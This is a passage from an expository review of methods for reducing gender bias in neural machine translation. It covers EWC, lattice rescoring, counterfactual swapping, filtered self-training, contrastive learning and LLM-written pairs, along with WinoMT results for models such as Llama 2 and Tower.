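where θⱼ⁰ is the value of weight j before fine-tuning and the sum runs over all weights. The setting λ controls how much the old task counts compared with the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value. The Fisher term Fⱼ is the stiffness of that spring.

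Saunders and Byrne estimate Fⱼ from samples of the original training data. Fⱼ measures how sharply the loss on that data rises when weight j moves away from its old value. A weight with a high Fⱼ stays almost fixed, so fine-tuning mostly changes weights that hardly affect ordinary translations.

Suppose the system could learn the new sentences by changing two weights by a total of 0.5, in any combination. The first weight matters for ordinary translation and has F = 8, while the second hardly matters and has F = 0.1. The penalty is lowest when the first weight changes by about 0.006 and the second by 0.494. If the penalty used the same F for both weights, each would change by 0.25, which would damage ordinary translation much more.

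Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this difference by training a network to recognise handwritten digits, then training it on the same digits with the pixels shuffled. Without a penalty, the network forgot the first task. With an equal penalty on all weights, it forgot much less but could not learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the second task well without forgetting the first.

In German, the BLEU loss fell from 1.9 with early stopping to 0.5 with EWC, but accuracy was four points lower. The trade-off was better in Spanish and Hebrew, where EWC recovered 0.5 and 0.4 BLEU and accuracy fell by less than one point.

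EWC can limit the gain partly because its Fisher term comes from the original data, which contain the stereotypes. Weights that make "doctor" masculine help the system predict those data, so EWC probably protects some of them too. EWC also needs some of the original training text and must store an old value and a Fisher term for every weight.

### Lattice rescoring

The other method keeps the original system and uses the fine-tuned one only to choose between gender forms. For "the doctor", it works like this:

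1. The original system translates the phrase as "der Arzt".
2. A program looks up the other gender forms of each word. "Der" can become "die", and "Arzt" can become "Ärztin". It puts these options into a lattice, a network in which every path is a possible translation. There are four paths here: "der Arzt", "der Ärztin", "die Arzt" and "die Ärztin".
3. The fine-tuned system reads the whole English sentence and looks for the most probable path. If the sentence later refers to the doctor as "she", it should choose "die Ärztin". Mismatches such as "die Arzt" should get a low probability.

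A long sentence can have too many paths to check, so the system builds the translation word by word and keeps only the four most promising partial translations at each step.

Rescoring the original system's output avoids most of the damage from forgetting because the vocabulary and word order still come from the original system. The converged German system lost 6.2 BLEU when it translated by itself, but only 0.2 when it rescored the original output. Rescoring with the system whose fine-tuning was stopped early did not lower BLEU in any of the three languages, and it still raised German accuracy to 74.5%.

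Rescoring with the converged system kept about 85% of its accuracy gain in German and 82% in Spanish, but less than 60% in Hebrew. Saunders and Byrne attribute the Hebrew result to the weak original system. Rescoring can change a person's gender only if the first translation contains some form of the right word, so it can't help if the system has translated "carpenter" as something else or left it out. The Hebrew lattice may also have lacked some valid forms, because its options came from a small set of gendered endings, while German and Spanish had full language-analysis programs.

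Rescoring runs two models on every sentence and needs a list of gender forms for every target language. Early stopping and EWC add no computation to translation once training is finished.

### Rescoring commercial translations

Since rescoring needs only a finished translation, it also works on systems whose weights and training data are secret. Saunders and Byrne applied it to translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from four commercial systems in 2019:

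| System | German, before and after | Spanish, before and after | Hebrew, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 74.1%, 82.0% | 47.3%, 65.8% | 48.1%, 63.9% |
| Google | 59.4%, 80.0% | 53.1%, 68.9% | 53.7%, 64.6% |
| Amazon | 62.4%, 81.8% | 59.4%, 71.1% | 50.5%, 62.8% |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6%, 78.4% | 45.6%, 66.0% | 46.6%, 62.5% |

In German, the four systems were 25.5 points apart before rescoring and 3.6 points apart afterwards. Microsoft's ΔS fell from 30.2 to 4.0. The final accuracy evidently depends more on the rescoring model and the list of gender forms than on the commercial system, so rescoring could harm a system that already handles gender better than the rescoring model does.

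Saunders and Byrne did not report BLEU for the rescored commercial translations. The small drop in BLEU on their own system's output suggests, but does not prove, that the commercial translations would also keep their quality.

### Swapped sentences with machine-made translations

Before settling on such a small set, one might try counterfactual augmentation on real text. Saunders and Byrne did this with all the training pairs that contain a gendered English word, about 2.1 million for German, and had the original system translate the swapped English sentences. To separate the effects of swapping and machine translation, they fine-tuned on four versions of the data:

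| Fine-tuning data | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 49.6% | 51.3% |
| Original pairs | 60.7% | 53.0% | 53.6% |
| Original English, machine translations | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Swapped English, machine translations | 63.0% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Original pairs and swapped pairs together | 64.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% |

Fine-tuning on the combined set, which is the usual form of counterfactual augmentation, raised accuracy by only 3.9 points in German and 3.2 in Spanish, and lowered it by three in Hebrew. It took several hours on one graphics card, compared with minutes for the 388 sentences. BLEU hardly changed, so there was little forgetting for EWC to prevent.

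Using the biased system to translate the new sentences limits the gain. Suppose "The engineer finished his work" is changed to "The engineer finished her work". If the system still translates "the engineer" as the masculine "der Ingenieur", fine-tuning on the new pair trains it to use the masculine form despite "her".

The Hebrew results fit this explanation. With the same English sentences, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with machine translations than with the original translations. Swapping the gendered words changed it by only another 0.6 points. In German, machine translations lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and swapping the words raised it by three, probably because the German system was better to begin with. The German system still produced at least 2.7 masculine translations for every feminine one after fine-tuning on any of the four sets.

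The 388 sentences avoid this problem because people checked their translations. That is feasible for one template and 194 job titles, but not for two million different sentences.

### The other person in the sentence

Each of the 388 sentences mentions only one person, so a system can learn to translate them by matching the job title's gender to the pronoun's, without working out whom the pronoun refers to. WinoMT sentences usually mention two people, but the test checks the gender of only one, so a system that gives both people the pronoun's gender gets a perfect score.

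In *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020) measured how often a translation gave a pronoun's gender to a second person whose gender was unknown. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", for example, "she" refers to the developer, and the designer's gender is unknown. After they fine-tuned on the control set and rescored the original output, the rate rose by 27.4 percentage points in German and 29.7 in Spanish.

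The other person in the sentence matched the pronoun's gender more often than the person it referred to did. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the systems had learned to apply the pronoun's gender to whoever comes first in the sentence. In WinoMT, that is the other person about two thirds of the time.

Translating the designer as a woman is not always an error, since the sentence doesn't specify the designer's gender. But the accuracy gain overstates how well the system interprets the sentence. The same translation would be wrong if earlier text had introduced the designer as a man.

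To fix this, they added a tag after each job title, marking the person as a woman or a man. They also wrote training sentences about two people of different genders, such as a female trainer and a male choreographer who "finished the work". These sentences contain no pronoun, so the system has to learn that each tag applies only to the word before it. At test time, the tag can come from the correct answers or from RoBERTa, which predicts whom the pronoun refers to.

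| Fine-tuning sentences | Tags at test time | German accuracy | German, second person | Spanish accuracy | Spanish, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60.1% | – | 49.6% | – |
| One person, pronoun | None | 82.3% | +27.4 | 66.3% | +29.7 |
| One person, tag | Correct | 84.1% | +24.2 | 70.9% | +13.2 |
| Two people, tags | Correct | 77.4% | +1.1 | 80.6% | +0.3 |
| Two people, tags | From RoBERTa | 79.9% | +3.7 | 77.7% | +6.4 |
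| Two people, tags | None | 57.5% | −5.8 | 47.9% | −2.5 |

The "second person" columns show the change in how often the second person in a sentence gets the pronoun's gender. Tags alone did not stop the model from making this error, but fine-tuning on sentences with two people nearly did. In Spanish, those sentences also raised accuracy by more than ten points compared with the untagged set.

This version needs another model to predict the tags. RoBERTa's tags matched the correct ones in 84% of sentences, but each WinoMT sentence has only one pronoun, and ordinary text is often more complicated. Without tags, accuracy fell slightly below that of the original system.

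### What the template leaves out

The template has no adjectives that describe the person, so it gives the model no examples of words such as Spanish "cansado" and "cansada" (tired). WinoMT checks only job titles, so it wouldn't reveal a problem with these adjectives or with gendered nouns such as the Spanish words for "friend" and "neighbour".

The 388 sentences use only "his" and "her", but Saunders and colleagues also tried sentences with "their". German and Spanish have no widely accepted neutral forms for most job titles, so the researchers invented placeholders for the neutral article and noun ending that users could later replace with forms of their choice. For the test, they rewrote 1,826 WinoMT sentences with "they", "them" or "their".

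The original systems used a neutral form in 2.7% of these sentences in German and 4.2% in Spanish. Adding neutral sentences to the untagged set raised this to 13.5% and 6.4%. Spanish improved less, probably because "su" can mean "his", "her" or "their", so the Spanish translation of the template does not show the difference. With tags, the best results were 27.3% in German and 56.5% in Spanish. These are low partly because the training data did not include neutral forms of most job titles in the test. A system apparently needs more examples to learn a new form than to use one like "Ärztin", which was in its original training data.

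### Overcorrection

Debiasing can also replace a masculine default with a feminine one. After training to convergence, Saunders and Byrne's German system produced 0.9 masculine translations for every feminine one. In Hebrew, the control set brought this ratio to 0.8. Both imbalances are small, but nearly all WinoMT sentences specify the tested person's gender, so the test reveals little about how a system translates when the English doesn't.

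In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) studied such sentences, but they debiased OPUS-MT by projection, using the setting Iluz and colleagues found best for hard debiasing. Their results therefore do not directly measure the effect of fine-tuning.

The original and debiased systems each produced 128 randomly sampled translations of every sentence. For "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair," the original system made the mechanic a woman in 72 of its 128 Ukrainian translations, and the debiased system did so in all 128. This was an improvement, because "she" makes the mechanic's gender clear.

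The debiased system overcorrected when "they" replaced "she". The mechanic's gender was now unknown, so an unbiased system should have produced a mixture of masculine and feminine forms. Instead, debiasing switched the system from always using the masculine to always using the feminine. In Spanish, French and Russian, however, the mechanic in the "they" sentence stayed masculine even after debiasing.

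To measure this across the dataset, Staliūnaitė and colleagues calculated the entropy of each sentence's sampled translations, meaning how much they differ from one another in meaning. Entropy should be higher when the gender is unclear. Their score is the average entropy of sentences with clear gender minus that of sentences with unclear gender, divided by the mean of the two, so a good system has a negative score.

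| Target language | Original system | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| French | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ukrainian | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Russian | −0.08 | 0.08 |

Projection brought the French score closer to the desired range but moved the Russian one out of it. Gender accuracy on clear sentences changed by less than one point in all four languages, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed either change. The entropy score can also miss problems, since Ukrainian has the best score after projection even though the mechanic sentence went from one extreme to the other.

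Fine-tuning on the 388 sentences carries a similar risk of overcorrection. Every sentence about an occupation contains "his" or "her", so the system isn't fine-tuned on any sentences that leave a person's gender open.

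## Can synthetic or monolingual data replace a balanced parallel corpus?

Balanced sentences from Wikipedia cover few occupations, and the 388 handwritten sentences all follow one template. Varied sentence pairs about female engineers and male nurses are rare, so researchers have looked for substitutes. They have automatically changed the gender in existing pairs, selected good examples from a system's own translations, and trained the encoder to give more weight to gender. More recently, they have used large language models to write the missing pairs.

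### Swapping gender on both sides

Saunders and Byrne swapped gendered words in English and had their biased system translate the results, so the new pairs contained many of its errors. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) instead edited the translations already in the corpus.

They began with 35–135 million training pairs per language and kept only those whose English sentence had exactly one gendered pronoun and one occupation, at most 20 words, and no proper names. They used at most ten pairs per occupation. In English, the program only has to swap the pronoun. "Her" can become "him" or "his", so the program uses a part-of-speech tagger to choose between them.

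The translation is harder. Naik and colleagues illustrate it with "Le soldat allemand est très content" (The German soldier is very happy):

1. A parser finds the grammatical links between the words. "Le" and "allemand" belong to "soldat", which is the subject of "content". Another program labels each word's gender and number.
2. The label of "soldat" changes from masculine to feminine.
3. A statistical model called a Markov random field decides which other labels have to change with it. These should be the labels of "le", "allemand" and "content", but not "est" or "très".
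4. A dictionary supplies "la" and "soldate". For words that are not in the dictionary, mostly adjectives, a trained inflection model produces the new forms, here "allemande" and "contente".

The result is "La soldate allemande est très contente".

The Markov random field comes from Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*. It gives every possible combination of labels m a probability

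Pr(m | T, p) ∝ ∏ φᵢ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

where the product runs over all links in the sentence. T is the tree of links, p the parts of speech, and ℓ the kind of link between words i and j. The factor ψ is high when the labels of two linked words agree as they normally do in that language. The factor φ is greater than 1 if a word keeps its old label and equals 1 otherwise, so the model changes a word only when agreement requires it.

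Suppose φ is 2.7 for keeping a label and 1 for changing it, and ψ is 10 when an adjective agrees with its noun and 1 when it does not. Once "soldat" has become feminine, leaving "allemand" masculine scores 2.7 × 1 = 2.7 and making it feminine scores 1 × 10 = 10, so the model changes the adjective.

When Zmigrod and colleagues trained a Spanish language model on text that included sentences with only the noun swapped, it came to rate the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" as more probable than the correct "el ingeniero bueno" (the good engineer). With their own method, the correct phrase stayed more probable, and a measure of gender stereotyping fell by a factor of 2.5 on average across Spanish, French, Italian and Hebrew.

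The Markov random field uses only labels and links, so it has no information about who a word refers to. In "Él es un ingeniero y escritor" (He is an engineer and a writer), it may change "ingeniero" but leave "escritor" masculine, because two nouns joined by "and" often refer to different people. In a test on sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, it found 74% of the necessary label changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew.

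Naik and colleagues had to add several fixes. The model rarely changed French and Italian articles, so they wrote a rule that always changes the occupation's article. They introduced the dictionary because the inflection model did badly on articles and often left the occupation itself unchanged. They also wrote rules for contractions, such as changing Spanish "de el" to "del".

### Results of swapping

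The fine-tuning set contains each original pair and its swapped version, so it is balanced within every occupation. It has only 413 pairs for Spanish, 1,019 for French and 1,041 for Italian. The table compares it with the 388 handwritten sentences and with mixtures that include 200 to 500 random pairs from the original training data. The table gives WinoMT accuracy in percent and BLEU averaged over two to four news test sets.

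| Fine-tuning data | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | French accuracy | French BLEU | Italian accuracy | Italian BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 36.4 | 53.5 | 35.0 | 41.2 | 34.7 |
| Handwritten | 76.8 | 35.9 | 78.2 | 34.0 | 56.8 | 34.0 |
| Handwritten and random | 75.9 | 36.3 | 72.2 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 34.9 |
| Swapped | 77.2 | 36.3 | 70.6 | 34.9 | 57.3 | 34.6 |
| All three | 78.8 | 36.4 | 75.1 | 34.7 | 60.2 | 34.5 |

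Fine-tuning on swapped pairs raised accuracy by 16 to 21 points and lowered BLEU by only about 0.1. The pairs come from the system's own training text, so they do not push it towards one unusual kind of sentence. Accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences, which the Wikipedia biographies had hardly improved, rose from 52.0% to 75.4% in Spanish, from 41.4% to 64.0% in French and from 34.9% to 56.6% in Italian.

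Adding random pairs to the handwritten set is a much simpler way to limit forgetting than elastic weight consolidation. It recovered all of the lost BLEU in Italian, most of it in Spanish and about two thirds in French. It lowered accuracy by about one point in Spanish and Italian, but by six points in French.

### When "she" becomes "il"

The French systems trained on swapped pairs began to translate "she" as "il" (he). Naik and colleagues traced this to errors in the pairs. One original sentence was "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling", where "he" is not the reporter. The program changed "he" to "she" in English but made the reporter female in French, which gave "Il n'a pas attendu que la journaliste l'appelle", so the system learned from this pair to translate "she" as "il".

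In another pair, the pronoun did refer to the person with the occupation, but the Markov random field did not link the two. As a result, "If the client does not like the photograph, she pays nothing" was paired with the French "Si la cliente n'aime pas la photographie, il ne paie rien". The original sentences contained about three times as many uses of "he" as "she", so the swaps produced many more false matches between "she" and "il" than between "he" and "elle". This probably explains why the systems did not make the opposite error. Spanish and Italian often leave out subject pronouns, which avoids or hides the problem.

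WinoMT can count a translation as correct even when it contains other gender errors. For "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", the French system trained on all three sets made both people women but translated "she" as "il" ("he"). The test counts this as correct because "la conductrice" (the driver) is feminine. Making both people feminine was common in all three languages, and Saunders and colleagues had seen the same problem after fine-tuning on handwritten sentences.

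### The tools that swapping needs

The method needs no new translations, but for each target language it requires:

- a parser and a program that labels gender and number;
- a treebank, which is a collection of sentences with hand-checked grammatical links, to train the Markov random field;
- an inflection model and a dictionary of masculine and feminine forms;
- rules for articles and contractions.

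Zmigrod and colleagues had 12,800–14,600 training sentences each for Spanish, French and Italian, and 5,241 for Hebrew. Their method was less accurate in Hebrew than in Spanish. In this form, the method requires a treebank, which languages with little digital text are the most likely to lack. These languages also have the fewest balanced translations. A small parallel corpus is also an obstacle, because few of its sentences will pass the selection rules. Naik and colleagues obtained their 413 Spanish pairs from a corpus of 77 million.

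### Filtering a system's own translations

English text without translations is plentiful. In *GFST* (gender-filtered self-training), Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) had a translation system create its own training pairs from such text. A biased system will get many of these translations wrong, so the method depends on discarding the errors before the system learns from them.

To find sentences about women, a program selects English sentences with at least one feminine pronoun and no masculine pronouns or other masculine words, such as "brother". The system translates them, and a grammatical analyser filters out any translation that lacks a grammatically feminine word or contains a masculine one. The program repeats the procedure with the genders reversed to find sentences about men, then cuts the larger set to the size of the smaller.

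For example, one English sentence described a girl rejecting the speaker's daughter, who considered the girl her best friend. The German translation called the girl "besten Freund", a male friend, so the filter discarded the pair.

The filter also rejects many correct translations, because nouns for objects have grammatical gender too. "Sie legte das Buch auf den Tisch" (She put the book on the table) fails because "Tisch" is masculine. Choubey and colleagues accept this loss to keep errors out. In German, 24% of feminine candidates passed, and in Russian 10%, but only 2–5% passed in French, Hebrew and Italian. One likely reason is that German and Russian also have a neuter gender, which the filter ignores, while in the other three languages every noun is either masculine or feminine.

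They then trained a new system from scratch on the original corpus and the filtered pairs:

| Target language | Original pairs | Feminine pairs kept | WinoMT accuracy, before and after | BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 5.2 million | 428,000 | 75.5%, 85.4% | 41.7, 41.8 |
| French | 35.7 million | 150,000 | 66.2%, 71.0% | 40.5, 40.2 |
| Hebrew | 180,000 | 29,000 | 47.5%, 48.6% | 23.4, 23.8 |
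| Italian | 161,000 | 81,000 | 38.8%, 50.0% | 34.5, 34.6 |
| Russian | 1.6 million | 184,000 | 34.1%, 39.0% | 25.7, 26.6 |

Average accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.8%. Adding the same number of random, unfiltered translations raised it only to 52.7%, so the benefit comes from choosing the sentences by gender, not from having more text. Most of the gain comes from the sentences about women. Adding only those gave 57.3%, while adding only sentences about men gave 52.8%.

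Fluent speakers also judged 100 translations per system. By their count, accuracy rose from 79% to 93% in German and from 50% to 65% in Italian, but in Russian it went from 80% to 79%. The automatic test gave the original Russian system 34%. The speakers accepted translations that fit either gender, but these made up at most 11% of any set, too few to explain the gap between 80% and 34%. The automatic test evidently mis-scores many Russian translations, so the five-point gain in the Russian score is doubtful.

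The averages may hide a weakness in this method. If the system always translates "the engineer" as a man, the filter rejects every sentence about a female engineer, while sentences about female nurses pass. The resulting corpus has equal numbers of women and men, but it is probably not balanced within occupations. A system can learn from its own translations only what it already translates correctly some of the time. This may be why Hebrew gained so little, even though Italian gained 11 points from a similarly small original corpus.

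The amount of computing needed depends on whether one retrains the system or fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning the existing system on the filtered pairs, mixed with an equal number of original pairs, raised average accuracy to 55.9%, achieving a little more than half the gain from retraining. BLEU stayed about the same except in Russian, where it fell by 1.1.

Choubey and colleagues also tried the reverse for German, translating real German sentences into English so that the German side contained no machine errors. Accuracy reached 87.7%, but they needed 90 million German sentences to get as many usable pairs as they had obtained from 26 million English ones.

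### Adding gender to the encoder's vectors

In *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that a system writes "der Arzt" for a female doctor because the vector for "doctor" contains too little information about the pronoun. They give the encoder's vectors the gender that the sentence establishes, instead of erasing gender from them.

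They select English sentences whose gendered words are all feminine or all masculine, and label each sentence accordingly. The encoder's token vectors are averaged into one vector h per sentence. Contrastive learning then pulls together the vectors of sentences with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. For each sentence, the loss is

L_GC = −Σ log [exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h, h*)/τ)]

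where sim is cosine similarity. The outer sum runs over the sentences h⁺ in the same training batch that have the same gender, plus a second version of the sentence itself computed with different dropout. The inner sum runs over these and the sentences of the other gender. The setting τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

If a sentence about a woman has a similarity of 0.8 both to another sentence about a woman and to one about a man, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the similarity to the sentence about the man to 0.6 and τ is 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

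The full training loss is

L = (1 − α)L_MT + αL_KD + λL_GC

with α = 0.4 and λ = 1. L_MT is the ordinary translation loss, and L_KD keeps the system's predictions close to those of a frozen copy of the original. These two terms are there to prevent forgetting.

The contrastive term uses only English text, but the translation loss needs parallel text. When Lee and colleagues used the contrastive term alone on SMaLL-100, a multilingual translation model, average WinoMT accuracy rose from 46.2% to 63.5%, compared with 67.4% for the full loss. However, after about 200 training steps, both accuracy and translation quality fell quickly.

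The parallel text does not have to contain gendered translations. Fine-tuning SMaLL-100 on English and Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, still improved gender accuracy in all ten WinoMT languages. Average accuracy was only 3.6 points lower than after fine-tuning on English and German.

### Results across languages

Lee and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones by fine-tuning SMaLL-100 on English–German data and testing the model in German and other languages. MT-GenEval, unlike WinoMT, consists of realistic sentences. Its score here is the percentage of translations that contain the correct gendered words and none of the wrong ones.

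| Fine-tuning method | WinoMT, German | WinoMT, nine other languages | MT-GenEval, German | MT-GenEval, seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 45.0 | 54.7 | 42.3 |
| Existing pairs, balanced overall | 72.9 | 49.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Gender-filtered self-training | 59.9 | 46.2 | 57.3 | 41.9 |
| 388 handwritten sentences | 78.0 | 52.7 | 58.7 | 45.1 |
| Contrastive learning | 84.7 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 56.2 |

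The handwritten sentences gained 20.6 points on WinoMT in German but only 4.0 on MT-GenEval, so much of their success seems to depend on how closely their template resembles the WinoMT sentences. Contrastive learning gained 27.3 points on WinoMT and 13.0 on MT-GenEval, so more of its improvement carries over to realistic text. It also helped almost as much in languages absent from the fine-tuning data, probably because all the target languages share one encoder.

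Filtered self-training did worse here than in the original study, where fine-tuning alone gained 7.7 points in German. The two studies used different models, so this doesn't rule out larger gains from retraining.

Contrastive learning also worked on two larger models, each with over a billion parameters. On WinoMT, average accuracy rose from 49.7% to 71.4% for M2M-100 and from 61.7% to 78.2% for NLLB-200. BLEU fell by about half a point in both but did not change in SMaLL-100. NLLB-200 translated best of the three but also relied most on stereotypes, and fine-tuning reduced its ΔS from 24.5 to 6.1. Training took a few thousand steps.

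### Adding information or erasing it

Contrastive learning moves the vectors of "nurse" in "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse" further apart, whereas erasure makes them more alike. Lee and colleagues found that the average distance between the two vectors, across 40 occupations, grew from 0.19 to 0.59. After training, a clustering algorithm split the vectors into two groups largely by the pronoun's gender, which it could not do before. The clusters were almost unrelated to the occupations' stereotypes both before and after training.

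This is worse by Kaneko and Bollegala's strict standard, but unlike projection, it gives a translation decoder the information needed to choose between "der Krankenpfleger" (male nurse) and "die Krankenpflegerin" (female nurse).

The method assigns one gender to a whole sentence and leaves out sentences that mention both, so the loss does not train the encoder to match each gender to the right person. In a sentence about a female doctor and a male nurse, it might shift both vectors toward the same gender, and WinoMT would not reveal this. The contrastive term also trains only the encoder, so it cannot teach the decoder a feminine job title it has never learned.

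### Pairs written by large language models

A single instruction to a large language model can replace the parser, the Markov random field and the dictionary. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 this way for a system that translates spoken English into Spanish and Italian text. When a woman says "I am a teacher", the Spanish should be "Soy profesora", but their system had learned from machine translations that mostly used "profesor".

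The researchers selected two million recorded utterances that contained words such as "I" or "my", half by women and half by men. GPT-4 rewrote each translation as a masculine and a feminine version, changing as few words as possible and keeping the gender of anyone else mentioned. They then fine-tuned the system on the versions that matched each speaker's gender, together with ordinary data to prevent forgetting.

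| Gendered words translated correctly | Spanish, before and after | Italian, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Female speaker, gender only in the voice | 10.1%, 87.1% | 8.8%, 84.7% |
| Male speaker, gender only in the voice | 98.6%, 96.9% | 96.6%, 96.1% |
| Gender clear from the words | 80.5%, 82.1% | 77.1%, 80.2% |

The large gains come from the system's new ability to use the speaker's voice, which written translation doesn't have. Where the words reveal the gender, as in WinoMT, accuracy rose by only two to three points, though the training did not target these cases. BLEU changed by less than one point in most categories and rose by 2.5 to 4 points for female speakers. Voice doesn't reliably indicate everyone's gender, so Bansal and colleagues also built a version that lets users choose the masculine or feminine form.

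They tested GPT-4's rewriting on a set with known answers, where it produced the correct gender for the speaker in 94% of Spanish cases and 93% of Italian cases. This required giving it ten examples and having it explain its reasoning. Without the explanations, it sometimes changed the gender of other people in the sentence. They did not report checking the two million translations they used for training.

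Zahraei and Emami (2025) checked their data much more thoroughly in *Translate With Care*, which studies translation into English from languages without gendered pronouns, such as Finnish and Turkish. GPT-4 generated 3,436 English sentences, and people checked each one and added 514 of their own. Google Translate then translated all of them into the other languages, and four native speakers corrected the translations.

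The researchers fine-tuned the translation model mBART-50 on 1,810 of these sentences, expanded to 5,430 by varying their structure. The fine-tuned model chose the expected pronoun in 87.6% of test sentences, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the fine-tuned model had learned the test's unusual convention of using "one" when a sentence does not reveal the person's gender, as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy". GPT-4 did slightly better on sentences where the context determines the pronoun. Fine-tuning also lowered general translation quality in all six languages, as measured by COMET.

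Checking a sample takes less work than correcting every sentence. *EuroGEST* (2025) describes a test set of automatically translated sentences in 29 languages. Expert translators checked 100 sentences per language and agreed with the automatic gender labels in 95.9% of cases, and in 94.5% for languages with grammatical gender. Standard filters for synthetic translations are less useful for catching gender errors. In *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025), a program discards GPT-4o translations that are in the wrong language, but a fluent sentence with the wrong gender would pass this check.

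Training on gender errors can strengthen the bias, a risk that *ConGA* (2026) points out for machine translations in general. Such errors are still common in some languages. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) had a compressed version of Lapa, a language model adapted to Ukrainian, correct the translations of two older systems after telling it which gender each occupation should have. Two Ukrainian speakers assessed the results, and for sentences such as "Anne is an experienced doctor", only 58–70% had the correct gender after correction. If this model were used to write feminine training examples, people would have to check them, or a filter would have to remove 30% or more.

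## Do large language models that translate still show the problem, and do these methods carry over?

Older translation systems are mostly encoder–decoders that learn from parallel text. Large language models usually have only a decoder, which takes the English sentence as part of a prompt and continues with the translation. The large language models of 2023 and 2024 did not consistently match pronouns to the right person more often than the older systems, even though they learn from far more text.

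### Minimal pair accuracy

A system can get many WinoMT sentences right without using the pronoun. If it always translates "librarian" as a woman, it is right whenever the librarian is a woman. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter score, minimal pair accuracy. They paired each of WinoMT's 1,584 stereotypical sentences with the anti-stereotypical sentence that differs only in the pronoun. For example, they paired "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" with the same sentence using "he".

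A pair counts as correct only if both translations are right, here "la bibliotecaria" for the woman and "il bibliotecario" for the man. A system that translates everyone as male scores zero, and so does one that always follows the stereotype, although each gets half of the individual sentences right.

### Llama 2 and Tower

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues applied this score to three 7-billion-parameter language models translating from English into Italian. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on a mix of ordinary and parallel text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on translation instructions paired with good responses. Comparing the three shows what each stage of training changed.

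| Model | WinoMT accuracy | Men | Women | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% |

The last three rows are older encoder–decoder models. The overall accuracies appear to count WinoMT's 240 gender-neutral sentences as errors, so the highest possible score would be about 94%.

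Further training on translation data had improved Llama 2's general translation quality, but it did not help with gender. Instruction tuning did. TowerInstruct gave the correct gender for about 540 more women than TowerBase, but for about 100 fewer men. Some of the loss for men may come from the test, which counts a translation as an error when the grammatical analyser finds no gender in it. This happened in 12.8% of TowerInstruct's translations, up from 10.3% for TowerBase.

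The older mBART still has the best overall scores, but TowerInstruct does better on stereotypically male jobs. For stereotypically female jobs, mBART got both sentences right in about 48% of pairs, compared with 37% for TowerInstruct. For stereotypically male jobs, the figures were 29% for mBART, 36% for TowerInstruct and only 7% for Llama 2. Llama 2 and TowerBase never translated "mechanic" as the feminine "la meccanica". TowerInstruct is therefore the best of the six at translating female mechanics, the kind of case in which a masculine default does the most harm.

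These results suggest that training on ordinary parallel text, even a lot of it, does little to make a model use pronouns when choosing grammatical gender. That is consistent with the surplus of masculine forms in such text. It is less clear whether instruction tuning helped because of cleaner translations, the choice of tasks or the different prompt format, since the study did not separate their effects. The study also covers only one language pair and one family of models, released in 2023 and 2024.

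To look for an explanation, the researchers measured how much attention each model gave to "she" while generating the job title in the pairs it translated correctly. In two attention heads of layer 15, the average weights were 0.11 and 0.12 in Llama 2, 0.17 and 0.16 in TowerBase, and 0.19 and 0.16 in TowerInstruct. Attention to the pronoun rose mainly during the training on translation data, but accuracy rose only with instruction tuning. They interpret this to mean that the first stage strengthened the link to the pronoun and the second allowed it to affect the output.

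The evidence for this is weak. The measurement covers 195 correctly translated pairs per model, so it doesn't show what goes wrong in the other pairs, and a high attention weight doesn't necessarily affect the translation.

### When the English leaves gender open

Manna and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" in the WinoMT sentences with "they" to find out which gender the models use by default. Italian still requires a masculine or feminine form for most of the job titles. Among translations with a recognisable gender, the masculine share was 85.3% for Llama 2, 85.6% for TowerBase and 75.2% for TowerInstruct. About half of the occupations in WinoMT are stereotypically female, so a model that followed only stereotypes would use the masculine about half the time. These models therefore have a strong masculine default in addition to any stereotypes about particular jobs.

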